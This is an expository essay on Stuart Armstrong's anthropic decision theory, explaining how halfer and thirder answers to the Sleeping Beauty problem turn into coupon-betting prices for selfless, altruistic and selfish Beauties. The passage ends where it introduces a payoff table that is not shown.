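# Selfish and altruistic Sleeping Beauty in Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

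## The Sleeping Beauty problem as a bet

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about self-locating belief, which is belief about who or where one is, or what day it is. Experimenters tell a perfectly rational subject, Beauty, that they will wake her once or twice depending on the toss of a fair coin, and that she will be unable to tell one awakening from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin fell heads? Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in 2000 and David Lewis for 1/2 in 2001, and philosophers still disagree. In 2011 Stuart Armstrong, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, asked instead what Beauty should pay for a bet on the coin. His answer is called anthropic decision theory (ADT), where "anthropic" describes reasoning that takes account of the reasoner's own existence. He argued that the right price depends on what Beauty wants, and above all on whether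 she cares about the other Beauties the experiment may create.

### Two versions of the experiment

In the standard version, the experimenters explain everything to Beauty on Sunday, toss the coin out of her sight and put her to sleep. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, then put her back to sleep that evening. If the coin fell heads, they never wake her again. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. The Monday Beauty and the Tuesday Beauty have the same memories and see the same room. In this section, "copy" means any such Beauty, whether the copies are one woman on different days or different women.

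The second version comes from Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. In an otherwise empty world a mindless machine, the incubator, tosses a fair coin. In the form Armstrong uses, it creates one Beauty on heads and two on tails, in separate identical rooms, and every Beauty knows the set-up but not her room number. (Bostrom's own coin runs the other way. Heads produces a black-bearded man and a white-bearded man, tails only the one with the black beard, and all of them sit in the dark.)

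In the standard version, Beauty exists on Sunday, before the experiment begins. She knows that the odds are even and can settle on a betting plan for all her later awakenings. One can then work out the right bet by asking what she would plan and requiring her later selves to stick to it. In the incubator version, nobody exists beforehand to make the plan. The versions also differ in a way that matters a good deal if Beauty is selfish. Monday's and Tuesday's Beauties are the same woman on different days, so if she is prudent, she has an ordinary reason to care about both days. The incubator's two Beauties seem to be different people, and it is an open question whether either has any reason to care how the other fares.

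### The halfer and thirder answers

The rival probabilities come from two rules of reasoning. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), Beauty reasons as if she were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in her world. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she were randomly selected from all possible observers, so her own existence is evidence for worlds with many observers.

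SSA assigns heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. If the coin landed heads, Beauty must be in Room 1, so that possibility gets the full 1/2. If it landed tails, she is equally likely to be in either room, so each room gets 1/4. SIA first multiplies each world's probability by its number of observers, which gives 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 2 for tails, or 1/3 and 2/3 after rescaling. The 2/3 for tails is then split equally between the two rooms, so each gets 1/3.

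| Assumption | Heads, Room 1 | Tails, Room 1 | Tails, Room 2 | Total for heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA (halfer) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| SIA (thirder) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

For the standard version, read Monday for Room 1 and Tuesday for Room 2.

When Beauty learns that she is in Room 1, she can rule out the Room 2 column and rescale the remaining probabilities. The thirder then gives heads a probability of 1/2, and the halfer gives it 2/3. Many philosophers find 2/3 hard to accept, since the coin is fair and Beauty has merely learned her room. Double halfers avoid it by holding on to 1/2 before and after. Bostrom argues against them with an example about beards. A man in the dark knows that a white beard would prove that the machine made two men. A black beard must therefore count at least a little against two men, and anyone who starts at 1/2 and stays there has ignored evidence.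 Bostrom adopts the SSA answer only provisionally and replaces it in a later chapter of the book.

Most published positions are thirder, according to Ackermans (2026), and *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* adds a new argument for that side. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on Monday and another early on Tuesday, however the coin fell. While dreaming she has learned nothing about the coin, so heads-Monday, heads-Tuesday, tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday should each get 1/4. When the experimenters wake her, she can rule out heads-Tuesday. The three remaining cases are equally likely, so the probability of heads is 1/3. A halfer can object that a Beauty who reasons in her dreams is not the Beauty of the original story, and Ackermans spends much of the paper answering that objection. Even if the argument works in the standard version, it does not carry over to the incubator, where on heads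 there is nobody in the second room to dream.

Running the experiment many times and counting correct guesses does not settle the matter, because the result depends on whether one counts Beauties or experiments. In 1,000 runs of the incubator, with 500 heads and 500 tails, the machine makes 500 Beauties on heads and 1,000 on tails. If every Beauty guesses tails, 1,000 of the 1,500 Beauties are right, or two thirds, but the guess is right in 500 of the 1,000 experiments, or half. Both calculations are correct, but the first favours the thirder and the second favours the halfer.

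The same split appears if each Beauty states a probability p for heads and is penalized by the square of her error. Adding up the penalties of all copies gives an expected total of ½(1 − p)² + ½ · 2p², which is smallest at p = 1/3. Averaging them within each experiment instead gives ½(1 − p)² + ½p², which is smallest at p = 1/2. Both sides accept these calculations, so repeating the experiment would not settle their disagreement about whether to minimize the total or the average.

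The disagreement does not arise in simpler cases where the number of people is fixed. Bostrom's chapter begins with a dungeon of a hundred prisoners, ninety of them in blue cells, who each guess the colour of their own cell. Betting on blue makes ninety per cent of them right, and because there are always a hundred prisoners, it makes no difference whether one counts by prisoner or by dungeon. In the incubator case, the coin toss determines how many people there are, so the two counts can differ. Bostrom also warns against judging a betting rule only by its number of winners. A rule that assigned each prisoner a colour by name, and happened to be right every time, would beat every other rule, but no prisoner would have any reason to adopt it beforehand.

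### The coupon

Betting requires choosing which count to use. The experimenters offer every copy of Beauty, at the same price, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails and nothing if it fell heads. Beauty's break-even price is the price at which she is indifferent between buying the coupon and refusing it.

If Beauty's purchase stood alone, her break-even price for the coupon would be her probability for tails. If she gives tails probability q and pays £x, she expects to gain £(q − x), so a halfer would pay up to £1/2 and a thirder up to £2/3. Halfer-like betting therefore means having a break-even price of £1/2, and thirder-like betting means having one of £2/3, whatever the bettor believes about the coin.

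On tails, there are two copies of Beauty who know the same things, reason in the same way and face the same offer, so if one buys a coupon, the other does too. The experimenters therefore sell one coupon on heads and two on tails. How much Beauty should pay depends on whether she takes the second purchase into account and whether she cares who gets the winnings, and her probability for tails doesn't determine either of these.

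### Linked decisions and Armstrong's rule

The two main theories of rational choice differ on the second purchase. Causal decision theory recommends the act whose own effects are expected to be best, and a Beauty who follows it treats her copy's choice as something she cannot influence. Evidential decision theory recommends the act whose performance should lead the agent to expect the most good. Under this theory, Beauty takes her own purchase as very strong evidence that her copy is buying too.

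Armstrong tries to avoid this dispute by treating Beauty as a computer program. Identical deterministic programs with identical inputs produce identical outputs, so a program can correctly rely on this fact when making its choice. He calls two decisions linked if both agents can prove that they will decide alike, even after taking into account that they know about the link. Agreement alone does not make decisions linked. Beauty and a stranger will both pick up a twenty-pound note, but if Beauty left hers, the stranger would still pick up his, while Beauty's copy would leave hers too.

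The requirement that the agents know their decisions are linked matters, as Armstrong shows with a numerical example. Two agents want to earn money for the same cause, but one of them dislikes trading and loses the equivalent of £0.05 if she buys. On tails both exist; on heads only one does, and it is equally likely to be either. Suppose the coupon costs £0.60. If each agent considers only her own purchase, she expects ½(−0.60) + ½(0.40), a loss of £0.10, and both refuse. If each supposes that their decisions are linked, the expected gain for the cause is ½(−0.60) + ½(2 × 0.40), or £0.10, which is still a gain of £0.05 for the agent who dislikes trading. Both therefore buy, which makes the supposition true. At £0.66, the same supposition gives an expected gain of £0.01 for the agent who doesn't mind trading and an expected loss of £0.04 for the one who does. The first would buy and the second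 would refuse, so the supposition would be false. This problem does not arise for identical copies with the same preferences.

ADT can now be stated in a sentence. An agent should find all the decisions linked with her own, and then choose as if she controlled every one of them, using the ordinary probabilities of the various worlds. For the coupon at price x, Beauty compares nobody's buying with everybody's buying, and the value of everybody's buying is

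½ × (the value to her of one copy losing x) + ½ × (the value to her of two copies each gaining 1 − x).

The halves in the expression are the coin's probabilities, unadjusted by SSA or SIA. Everything else in it comes from Beauty's preferences. If she adds up the copies' winnings, she will bet like a thirder, and if she averages them, she will bet like a halfer. ADT also avoids an old problem with SSA, which requires choosing in advance which observers belong to the "reference class" from which chance is supposed to have picked one, and which gives different probabilities for different classes. ADT's own class consists of the linked decisions, so nobody has to choose it.

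The rule is closely related to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, judged by the beliefs she had before observing anything. A policy is a complete plan of what to do on each possible observation. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent who starts with $100 and has seen heads can only lose by paying. But a policy of paying leaves her with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing always leaves her with $100, so under UDT she pays.

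ADT, as Armstrong first formulated it, lets ordinary evidence change the probabilities of the worlds. This makes no difference for the coupon, because at least one Beauty wakes whichever way the coin lands. Waking therefore provides no ordinary evidence, and the calculation is the same under both theories.

### Preferences with "me" in them

The expression above uses the value of an outcome to Beauty, but on tails there are two Beauties. If they are altruists of the same kind, they rank all outcomes alike, so it does not matter whose valuation we use. Selfish Beauties are harder to deal with because their preferences are indexical, meaning that they are stated with a word such as "me" or "my", which refers to something different for each speaker. Armstrong illustrates this with two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country, right or wrong". In a sense they have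 the same preference, but if their countries go to war, each wants the other's to lose. Similarly, two Beauties who each want money "for me" may have identical thoughts, but a pound delivered to Room 1 satisfies only one of them. If both instead want the greatest total winnings across the two rooms, the same outcome satisfies both.

UDT has no obvious place for indexical preferences. Dai's 2009 post defines the agent's preferences over histories of entire worlds, and these histories don't specify which person is "me". Dai has since listed this as an unsolved problem, writing in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that UDT deals with indexical values only by implicitly assuming that the agent has none. Since ADT closely resembles UDT, selfish Beauty is probably the hard case for ADT too.

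### How the theory developed

The central idea is older than Armstrong's paper. In *no need for anthropic reasoning*, posted to a mailing list in February 2001, Dai (2001) complained that choosing a reference class is difficult and proposed doing without one. He imagined an oracle that answers a question by finding every instance of itself facing the same question, working out what would follow if they all gave a given answer, and choosing the answer with the best results. He suggested that a person facing a bet on a coin could do the same and would never need to ask how probable heads is. Jacques Mallah, another member of the list, objected that anthropic reasoning is for finding things out and decision theory is for getting what one wants. Dai replied that without a decision theory, nothing constrains how one reasons about such matters.

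Armstrong published his paper in 2011, along with a series of six posts on the forum LessWrong, and Dai responded by asking him to cite the 2001 message. The request was fair, because the message already contains the step of choosing for all indistinguishable instances at once. Armstrong added the sorting of agents by how they value one another and the betting prices that follow from it. He dealt with the selfish Beauty in the fourth post, *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), whose full title names both her and the average-utilitarian Beauty. When Armstrong (2021) collected the series on one page, in *Anthropic Decision Theory*, he added a later post titled "'Solving' selfishness for UDT" (the inner quotation marks are his). He had also revised the paper in 2017, and the revised version gives a different answer for the selfish Beauty.

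## Altruistic Beauties and what their bets say about probability

ADT determines what an altruistic Beauty should pay for the coupon without first settling how probable heads is. Armstrong (2011) works out the prices in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* and concludes that anthropic probabilities are merely tools with no objective meaning of their own. This conclusion is far more contentious than the prices, which take only a few lines of arithmetic.

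### The prices

The easiest Beauty to deal with wants nothing for herself. Armstrong calls her selfless: she is devoted to some outside cause, admirable or dreadful, and money matters to her only as a means to it. Suppose that every pound does the cause equal good. If the copies buy at price £x, the cause loses £x on heads, when there is one buyer, and gains £(1 − x) twice on tails. The expected gain is

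½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. She therefore pays up to £2/3, like a thirder.

A total altruist has a different motive, since she values the winnings for the good they do each winner, but her calculation is the same because she adds up the copies' gains and losses. Her altruism need only extend to the other copies of Beauty. She may refuse to share a chocolate bar with Snow White, provided she doesn't mind whether she or the other Beauty eats it. Her attitude to everyone else doesn't affect the calculation, because only copies of Beauty buy coupons and nobody else gains or loses by the purchase.

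An average altruist divides the total by the number of copies. On tails each of the two gains £(1 − x), so the average gain is also £(1 − x), and the expected value of buying is

½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x.

The average altruist pays up to £0.50, like a halfer, so at a price of £0.60 she expects to lose £0.10 and refuses. The total altruist expects to gain £0.10 at that price and buys. They can make these different choices while agreeing on every fact in the story, including that the coin is fair.

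Armstrong describes a case in which Beauty might average over the days of her own life, as the standard version would require, odd as that may seem. The experimenters pay her in chocolate, which she eats at once, and they wake her for good a week later. Because of the drug, she then remembers only one day's chocolate, even if she ate some on two days. If she values remembered pleasure, the second helping adds nothing.

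### From Sunday to the incubator

These sums treat Beauty as if she were choosing for every copy at once, and Armstrong defends that with two principles. In his revised paper, he calls the first anthropic diachronic consistency ("diachronic" means across time). If Beauty's knowledge and preferences stay the same, her earlier self should never give up anything of value to change what her later self will do. A trader could exploit a Beauty who broke this rule by selling her something on Sunday and predictably buying it back for less on Monday. This principle is enough in the standard version, because on Sunday a selfless Beauty wants her later selves to buy at any price below £2/3, so they should do that when they wake.

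One reader of *Anthropic Decision Theory III*, the 2011 post in which Armstrong set out this argument, objected that the later Beauties have information that Sunday's Beauty lacks. Small differences between awakenings could matter too. If Beauty rolls a die each time she wakes, her chance of seeing at least one six is 1/6 with one awakening and 11/36 with two, so a six looks like evidence for tails. Armstrong's paper allows for this by applying the principle to conditional decisions, such as "buy if I roll a six". Sunday's Beauty can plan for each face of the die, and a total altruist's best plan is to buy below £2/3 whichever face comes up.

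The incubator version has no Sunday, so it needs the second principle as well, that of irrelevant outside details. If a change to the story leaves the deciding Beauties' information, preferences and options alone, it should leave their choices alone. One may therefore add an earlier Beauty who does the planning. (Selfish Beauties need a third principle, because they want different things from one another.)

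The added Beauty is harmless for the selfless Beauty, because the newcomer buys no coupon and so doesn't affect the cause's balance. She is also harmless for the total altruist, because her welfare adds the same amount whether or not the others buy. But if the average altruist counts the newcomer in the average, a loss of £x on heads lowers it by x/2, and two gains of £(1 − x) on tails raise it by 2(1 − x)/3. These balance at x = 4/7, so the average altruist's break-even price rises from £0.50 to about £0.57. The addition is therefore harmless only if the newcomer is left out of the average. Armstrong's requirement that preferences stay fixed ensures this, but it also makes the newcomer only a planning device.

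In 2011 Armstrong recognised that some readers would find it too strong to assume that adding or removing a copy makes no difference. He offered what he took to be an equivalent wording, that identical agents with the same preferences should decide as if they were one agent controlling all their linked decisions. This wording states the assumption more openly, but it also comes close to assuming ADT outright. A causal decision theorist who thinks Beauty is responsible only for her own purchase has little reason to accept it.

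### Outsiders and reference classes

The £4/7 is one case of a general formula. Suppose that an average altruist also cares about N outsiders, whom the bets do not affect. Buying lowers the average by x/(1 + N) on heads and raises it by 2(1 − x)/(2 + N) on tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, she breaks even when

x/(1 + N) = 2(1 − x)/(2 + N), or x = (2 + 2N)/(4 + 3N).

The price is £0.50 with no outsiders and about £0.64 with eight, so she would buy the £0.60 coupon with eight outsiders but refuse it with none. As N grows, the price approaches £2/3, because one more person in a large population hardly changes the number she divides by, and two gains therefore count for almost twice as much as one.

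Armstrong points out that SSA behaves in the same way when its reference class grows, and here the match is exact. If the class includes N outsiders, a randomly selected member is a Beauty with probability 1/(1 + N) on heads and 2/(2 + N) on tails. Finding that she is a Beauty therefore favours tails, and Bayes' theorem gives tails a probability of (2 + 2N)/(4 + 3N).

The formula is easier to accept as a price than as a probability. A believer in SSA must explain why the existence of eight strangers unconnected with the experiment should change her confidence in how a coin fell. The average altruist only has to say whom she cares about, and if she cares only about her copies, her price stays at £0.50. The choice of whom to count is still awkward, but it is now an ethical question, and not a settled one. Anyone who thinks average welfare is what matters must say whose welfare belongs in the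 average.

Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument similarly. The usual version applies SSA to the human race. If humanity has a long future, we are surprisingly early members of it, so we should expect a short one. Suppose instead that an average altruist thinks a short and a long history equally likely, and that the long one would contain a thousand times as many people. Coupon X pays £1 to someone alive now if the history is short, and coupon Y pays the same person £1 if it is long. A pound raises the average a thousand times as much in the short history, so the altruist values X a thousand times as highly as Y. She therefore bets as if the short history were far more likely, even though she thinks the two are equally likely.

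### Four ways to reach a price

A more traditional Beauty would start with a probability from SSA or SIA and then apply causal or evidential decision theory. Her price depends on both choices and on what she values.

| Decision theory | Probability rule | Price if she values total winnings | Price if she values average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | SSA | £1/2 | £1/3 |
| Causal | SIA | £2/3 | £1/2 |
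| Evidential | SSA | £2/3 | £1/2 |
| Evidential | SIA | £4/5 | £2/3 |

In the column for total winnings, each causal Beauty pays a price in pounds equal to her probability of tails. The evidential halfer counts two gains on tails, so she pays £2/3.

The evidential thirder counts the second copy twice, once in her probability for tails and again in the number of winning coupons. If a coupon costs x, her expected gain is ⅓(−x) + ⅔ · 2(1 − x), which is zero when x is £4/5. At £0.75 she buys, because she expects to gain about £0.08. But in 1,000 experiments split evenly between heads and tails, she would lose £375 on heads and win £250 on tails.

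Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, credits Briggs with showing in 2010 that such a Beauty is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts individually but that together guarantee a loss. In a simple example, she takes an even bet on Sunday that wins £2.50 on heads and loses £2.50 on tails. At each awakening she takes a bet that wins £1 on tails and loses £3 on heads, which by her reckoning is worth ⅓(−3) + ⅔ · 2, or about £0.33. She loses £0.50 either way, since her total is 2.50 − 3 on heads and 2 − 2.50 on tails. Causal halfers are also open to a Dutch book, which Christopher Hitchcock published in 2004.

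One can defend the evidential thirder's beliefs without defending her bets. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (EDT is evidential decision theory) argues that her bets cause trouble only under further conditions, most notably that she is altruistic towards others in her position, and that there is no reason for her beliefs to depend on those conditions. On this view, an evidential thirder who dislikes losing £125 should change how she bets but keep her opinion of the coin.

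### Are the probabilities idle?

In the two middle rows, a Beauty who combines SIA with responsibility for her own share of a joint decision behaves exactly like one who combines SSA with responsibility for the whole decision. Armstrong draws the bolder conclusion that "1/3" and "1/2" mean nothing if they never lead to different actions. He compares them to shouts of "Vive la revolution!" and "Vive le Roi!". We expect two people shouting these to act differently sooner or later, and if they never do, he thinks their shouts mean nothing either.

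The middle rows agree about the coupon, but not about everything. Conitzer has a counterexample, restated here with coloured rooms. A three-sided coin lands heads, tails or edge with equal probability, and Beauty wakes twice in every case. On heads she wakes once in a red room and once in a white one, on tails once in a blue room and once in a white one, and on edge once in a red room and once in a blue one. She has nothing to decide in a white room. In a red or blue room she must choose Left, which pays £3 on heads or tails, or Right, which pays £2 on edge.

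When Beauty wakes in the red room, halfers and thirders agree that heads and edge are equally likely. A causal Beauty compares £1.50 for Left with £1 for Right and chooses Left. An evidential Beauty expects to make the same choice in the blue room, so she values Right at ½ × £4, or £2, and chooses Right. Before the toss, a plan of always choosing Left is worth £2 and always choosing Right only about £1.33. The causal thirder therefore follows the better plan and the evidential halfer the worse one, so the two positions are not interchangeable.

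ADT would make the same mistake if Beauty first used the colour of her room to rule out tails and then added up the winnings from both linked choices. Armstrong can avoid this because he lets "decisions" include precommitments, and a Beauty who had committed before the toss would choose Left. UDT avoids the mistake by never updating.

The inference also has a simpler problem. The Beauties in the middle rows differ in both probability and decision theory, and for the coupon these differences cancel. If we hold a Beauty's decision theory fixed, her probability changes what she pays. A causal Beauty who values total winnings pays £1/2 as a halfer and £2/3 as a thirder. Armstrong can reply that we cannot tell from the price alone which combination of probability and decision theory produced it. But we could find out her decision theory separately, in a case where nobody disputes the probabilities.

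Conitzer's Three Awakenings, a game with no coin, could show whether Beauty reasons causally or evidentially. She wakes three times without remembering the other awakenings, and each time presses Left or Right. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300; if both are Right, it raises it from nothing to $100. A causal Beauty therefore presses Right every time and collects $100, while an evidential Beauty presses Left every time and collects $200. Someone who had watched her play and knew what she values could then work out her probability for tails from her coupon price.

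### The question about belief

A more basic objection, similar to Mallah's objection to Dai, is that the puzzle is about how confident Beauty should be and doesn't involve a coupon. The LessWrong contributor Manfred makes a version of this objection, arguing that probabilities encode an agent's information regardless of what she values. If Beauty became fonder of her copy overnight, she would have a reason to pay more for the coupon, but she would have learned nothing about the coin.

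This seems right as far as it goes. An evidential halfer may pay £0.60 for her copy's sake and still be no more surprised by heads than by tails when she leaves the room. Her credence of 1/2 does affect what she does, in combination with everything else about her. That is the reply to Armstrong, who would ask what the credence amounts to if it makes no difference to her actions. Beliefs normally work this way. For example, we can't tell from someone's umbrella how likely she thinks rain is unless we also know how much she minds getting wet.

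The distinction matters more in cosmology than for coupons. In *A Stranger Priority?*, Carlsmith (2022) treats anthropic reasoning as an attempt to assign credences both to what the world is like and to who one is in it, and argues that SIA does this better than SSA. The best-known objection to SIA is Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. Physicists are undecided between a universe with a trillion observers and one with a trillion trillion, and the philosopher concludes, before anyone has run the deciding experiment, that the larger is a trillion times more likely. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting that conclusion.

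Armstrong's treatment makes the philosopher less odd. If he is a total altruist, he can bet on the larger universe at a trillion to one while thinking the two universes equally likely, because a trillion times as many philosophers win the same bet there. This explains his bet but doesn't settle which universe the physicists should expect, the question that SIA and SSA were supposed to answer.

The choice between totals and averages also arises without money or altruism. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, asks which beliefs Beauty should plan on Sunday to wake up with if she only wants them to be accurate. As with the squared penalties, averaging leads to 1/2 and adding up leads to 1/3. Schwarz prefers averaging because, if accuracy scores are positive, adding them up implies that it would be better to split into very many people with badly mistaken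 beliefs than to remain one person with excellent ones. But he accepts that Beauty's evidence when she wakes supports 1/3, and he suspects that halfers and thirders have been answering different questions. Armstrong's diagnosis is similar, but the ambiguity Schwarz finds is about what makes a belief rational, so specifying how altruistic Beauty is would not remove it.

### Judging beliefs by their results

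Perhaps betting can settle the dispute in another way, by showing which beliefs lead Beauty to the best choices. Conitzer proves a result of this kind for what he calls additive games, where nothing Beauty does at one awakening affects what happens or what she knows at another, and each choice contributes separately to her total payment. In every such game, a causal thirder maximises her expected payment as judged before the toss, but a causal halfer sometimes doesn't.

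In the expected total calculated on Sunday, each awakening is weighted by the probability of the toss result that produces it. The proof works because a thirder's credences in the awakenings she cannot tell apart are in the same proportions. A halfer splits the probability of tails between two awakenings, so she gives each too little weight. Suppose Left pays 3 on heads and Right pays 2 at each tails awakening. The halfer chooses Left, which has an expected total of 1.5, although Right has an expected total of 2.

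The theorem does not require Beauty to be a total altruist. An average altruist can count each tails purchase at half stakes, which keeps the game additive. Using SIA's probabilities and causal decision theory, she then pays £1/2, as in the table, which is also her best price as judged on Sunday. So a thirder can bet like a halfer while still assigning heads a probability of 1/3.

Conitzer does not think this settles the matter, because in Three Awakenings the causal Beauty has faultless credences and still gets the worse result. He sharpens the point by adding a biased coin. With probability 99 per cent the game goes ahead as before; otherwise Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she reverses these probabilities in her mind, she always presses Left and does better on average, although her belief about the coin is clearly wrong. A halfer can also deny that Beauty, once awake, should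 still try to do what looked best on Sunday.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far the connection between causal decision theory (CDT) and thirding extends. Their main example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box and leave a second one containing $1,000. CDT normally recommends taking both. But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, she may be the simulation, in which case taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it.

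Newcomb's problem can have the same structure as Sleeping Beauty when the predictor is only 75 per cent accurate. This happens if the predictor tosses a coin, decides at random whether to fill the box on heads, and runs a simulation of the chooser on tails, so that there is one chooser on heads and two on tails. A thirder gives probability 1/3 to being the simulation, so she weights the $1,000,000 by 1/3 and the $1,000 by 2/3. A planner would have used the same ratio beforehand, because taking one box raises the chance of the million by 1/2 and costs $1,000 for certain. A halfer uses weights of 1/4 and 3/4, which give the million too little weight, though at these stakes she still takes one box.

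Cooper and colleagues generalise thirding to cases where other parties' behaviour depends on the agent's policy in more complicated ways. If the dependence is differentiable, causal decision theory always allows the policy that is best in advance. With some kinds of discontinuous dependence, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can guarantee this. The generalised rule applies even when the predictor simulates nobody, in which case the agent must give some credence to being part of the predictor's reasoning. Armstrong could fairly say that a credence chosen for such reasons is a tool, and a defender of SIA who wants to know what the world is like will find it a strange sort of belief.

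Armstrong's position had softened somewhat by 2021. He considered a coin that is equally likely to be fair, biased 3/4 towards heads or biased 3/4 towards tails. You eat a cake, look at the coin and see tails, which raises your probability of tails on the next toss to 7/12. You then learn that if the coin had landed heads, the cake would have been poisoned and you would have died before looking. He argued that 7/12 is still correct, and that one could confirm it by tossing the survivors' coins again. On this argument, anthropic probabilities of this sort are ordinary probabilities and can be used in the usual way. But the argument leaves out exact copies, which are what make Beauty's case hard. Armstrong (2021), in *Anthropics*, still maintained that the rival theories of anthropic probability answer different questions.

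## Two meanings of a selfish Beauty

In 2011 Armstrong put the selfish Beauty's break-even price at £1/2, the same as the average altruist's. In 2014 two LessWrong contributors argued for £2/3. His 2017 revision of the paper gives both prices, one for each of two kinds of selfishness. These differ only in how Beauty values a world in which she does not exist.

### The 2011 argument

Armstrong could derive the altruists' prices from consistency over time because a planner and her successors wanted the same things. Selfish copies want different things, and Armstrong accepted that the principle does not apply to them.

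He compared the selfish Beauty with the average altruist instead. If every copy buys at £x, the selfish Beauty loses x on heads and gains 1 − x on tails. Her copy gains as well, but she doesn't care about that. The average altruist's payoffs are also −x and 1 − x. Both cases have the same coin, number of copies and offer, and in both the copies must all buy or all refuse.

Armstrong derived a price from this likeness by adding a principle. Agents in two situations should make the same decision if the situations have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities for each decision, and everyone involved knows this. The average altruist pays up to £1/2, so the selfish Beauty should too.

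The words "same set-up" were a repair. In the comments on the post, Manfred had described a machine that tosses two coins. It makes one Beauty on heads-heads, nobody on heads-tails, and one Beauty on each of tails-heads and tails-tails. As before, there is one possible Beauty who loses x by buying and there are two who gain 1 − x. But no two of them share a world, so there is nothing to average, and the average altruist now values buying at

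¼(−x) + ¼(1 − x) + ¼(1 − x) = ½ − 3x/4.

She pays up to £2/3. The copies' payoffs match those in the original story, but the price has changed. Armstrong therefore required matching situations to have the same possible worlds with the same number of people in each.

Manfred still objected that a Beauty might have exactly the average altruist's utilities but give tails double weight because it contains two copies, in which case she would pay £2/3 in the original story. Armstrong can reply that ADT uses the coin's ordinary probabilities and doesn't allow the extra weight. That is true, but it means that only someone who already accepts much of ADT will find the principle persuasive.

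The revised paper keeps the principle under the name "irrelevant inside details", and Armstrong considers it the least intuitive of his three. He expects causal decision theorists to object that linked decisions indirectly introduce evidential reasoning. He suggests that selfish agents could treat the principle as a deal, since each would like all the others to follow it.

### A gnome in every cell

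The argument that changed Armstrong's mind left the principle alone and attacked the claim that the payoffs match. In *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), the LessWrong contributor Beluga puts a gnome in each of the incubator's two cells before the toss. On tails, a gnome is certain to see a human appear. On heads the machine fills only one cell, and since the gnome doesn't know which, its chance of seeing someone is 1/2. A gnome that does see a human should therefore give tails a probability of

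(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 2/3.

The gnome has existed all along, so its evidence is ordinary, and halfers have no special reason to dispute it. The gnome now adopts the human's goal and advises her. If she is selfish, it tells her to pay up to £2/3, and Beluga sees no reason for her to ignore that advice.

One reason might be that the gnome gives bad advice to other people. It would also tell an average altruist to pay £2/3, and by the double count described earlier it would send a total altruist up to £4/5. Another contributor, lackofcheese, explained the errors by giving the gnome a fixed goal from the start. Suppose that it cares only about the money of whoever occupies its own cell. There is a chance of 1/4 that the coin falls heads and the cell stays empty, 1/4 that it falls heads and a human appears there, and 1/2 that it falls tails. The value of advising everyone to buy is then

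¼ · 0 + ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − 3x/4,

which gives £2/3. A gnome working for average altruists must care about the average across both cells. If its own cell is empty, the human next door has still lost x, so the zero becomes −x, the total becomes ½ − x, and the price falls to £1/2. The original gnome misled the altruist because it ignored the neighbour's loss. It did not mislead the selfish human, who has no interest in what a stranger loses in a world without her.

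The false premise in the 2011 argument is that the selfish Beauty and the average altruist always have the same payoffs. They do in every world where they exist, but their payoffs can differ in worlds where they don't. Armstrong had compared only the payoffs of existing agents, and he acknowledged the point in the discussion.

He then asked what would happen if the gnome in the empty cell had other preferences. If it hated the human next door, it would count her loss of x as a gain of x, and the gnomes would recommend buying at any price below £1. If the gnome in the empty cell gives the neighbour's money a weight of w, the break-even price is 2/(3 + w), which is £1/2 when w is 1, £2/3 when w is 0 and £1 when w is −1. Beluga answered that a selfish human should follow a gnome only if it shares her goal when she exists and is indifferent when she does not. This makes w zero only for a human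 who is herself indifferent to worlds without her, and a selfish person may not have to be indifferent to them.

### Jack, Roger and Snow White

Armstrong took up that question in an October 2014 post. He called the two people in the tails world Jack and Roger, and had Jack reason as lackofcheese had. On heads, only one of them exists. Jack doesn't care about a world with only Roger in it, so he pays up to £2/3.

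But Armstrong suspected that this argument depended largely on the names. The people the incubator creates are exactly alike, so a name may be only a label. Jack could equally well say that on heads there is one person with his mind and memories, and that he sees no real difference whether that person is Jack or Roger. He then counts the loss on heads in full and pays up to £1/2. In support, Armstrong asked whether you would treat a friend any differently if someone told you that she was really a perfect copy and that the original had never existed.

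Armstrong concluded that both Jacks are selfish. When a person has one future and no duplicates, being selfish ordinarily means caring about his own future and not other people's. Both of Jack's preferences fit that meaning. They differ only in cases that the ordinary idea never covered, so Armstrong thought it pointless to argue over which was genuinely selfish. Beluga had already raised the possibility that "selfish" has no single meaning in such cases, and Dai had suspected, in *Where do selfish values come from?*, that selfishness might pose as many philosophical problems as altruism.

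In the 2017 paper, Armstrong replaces Jack and Roger with Sleeping Beauty and Snow White and names the two preferences. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty values only Sleeping Beauty, and is indifferent to a world that contains Snow White alone. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty values only herself if both exist, but if only one exists, she values whichever one it is. The table shows what buying at £x is worth to Sleeping Beauty. Armstrong gives the payoffs and the chances, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

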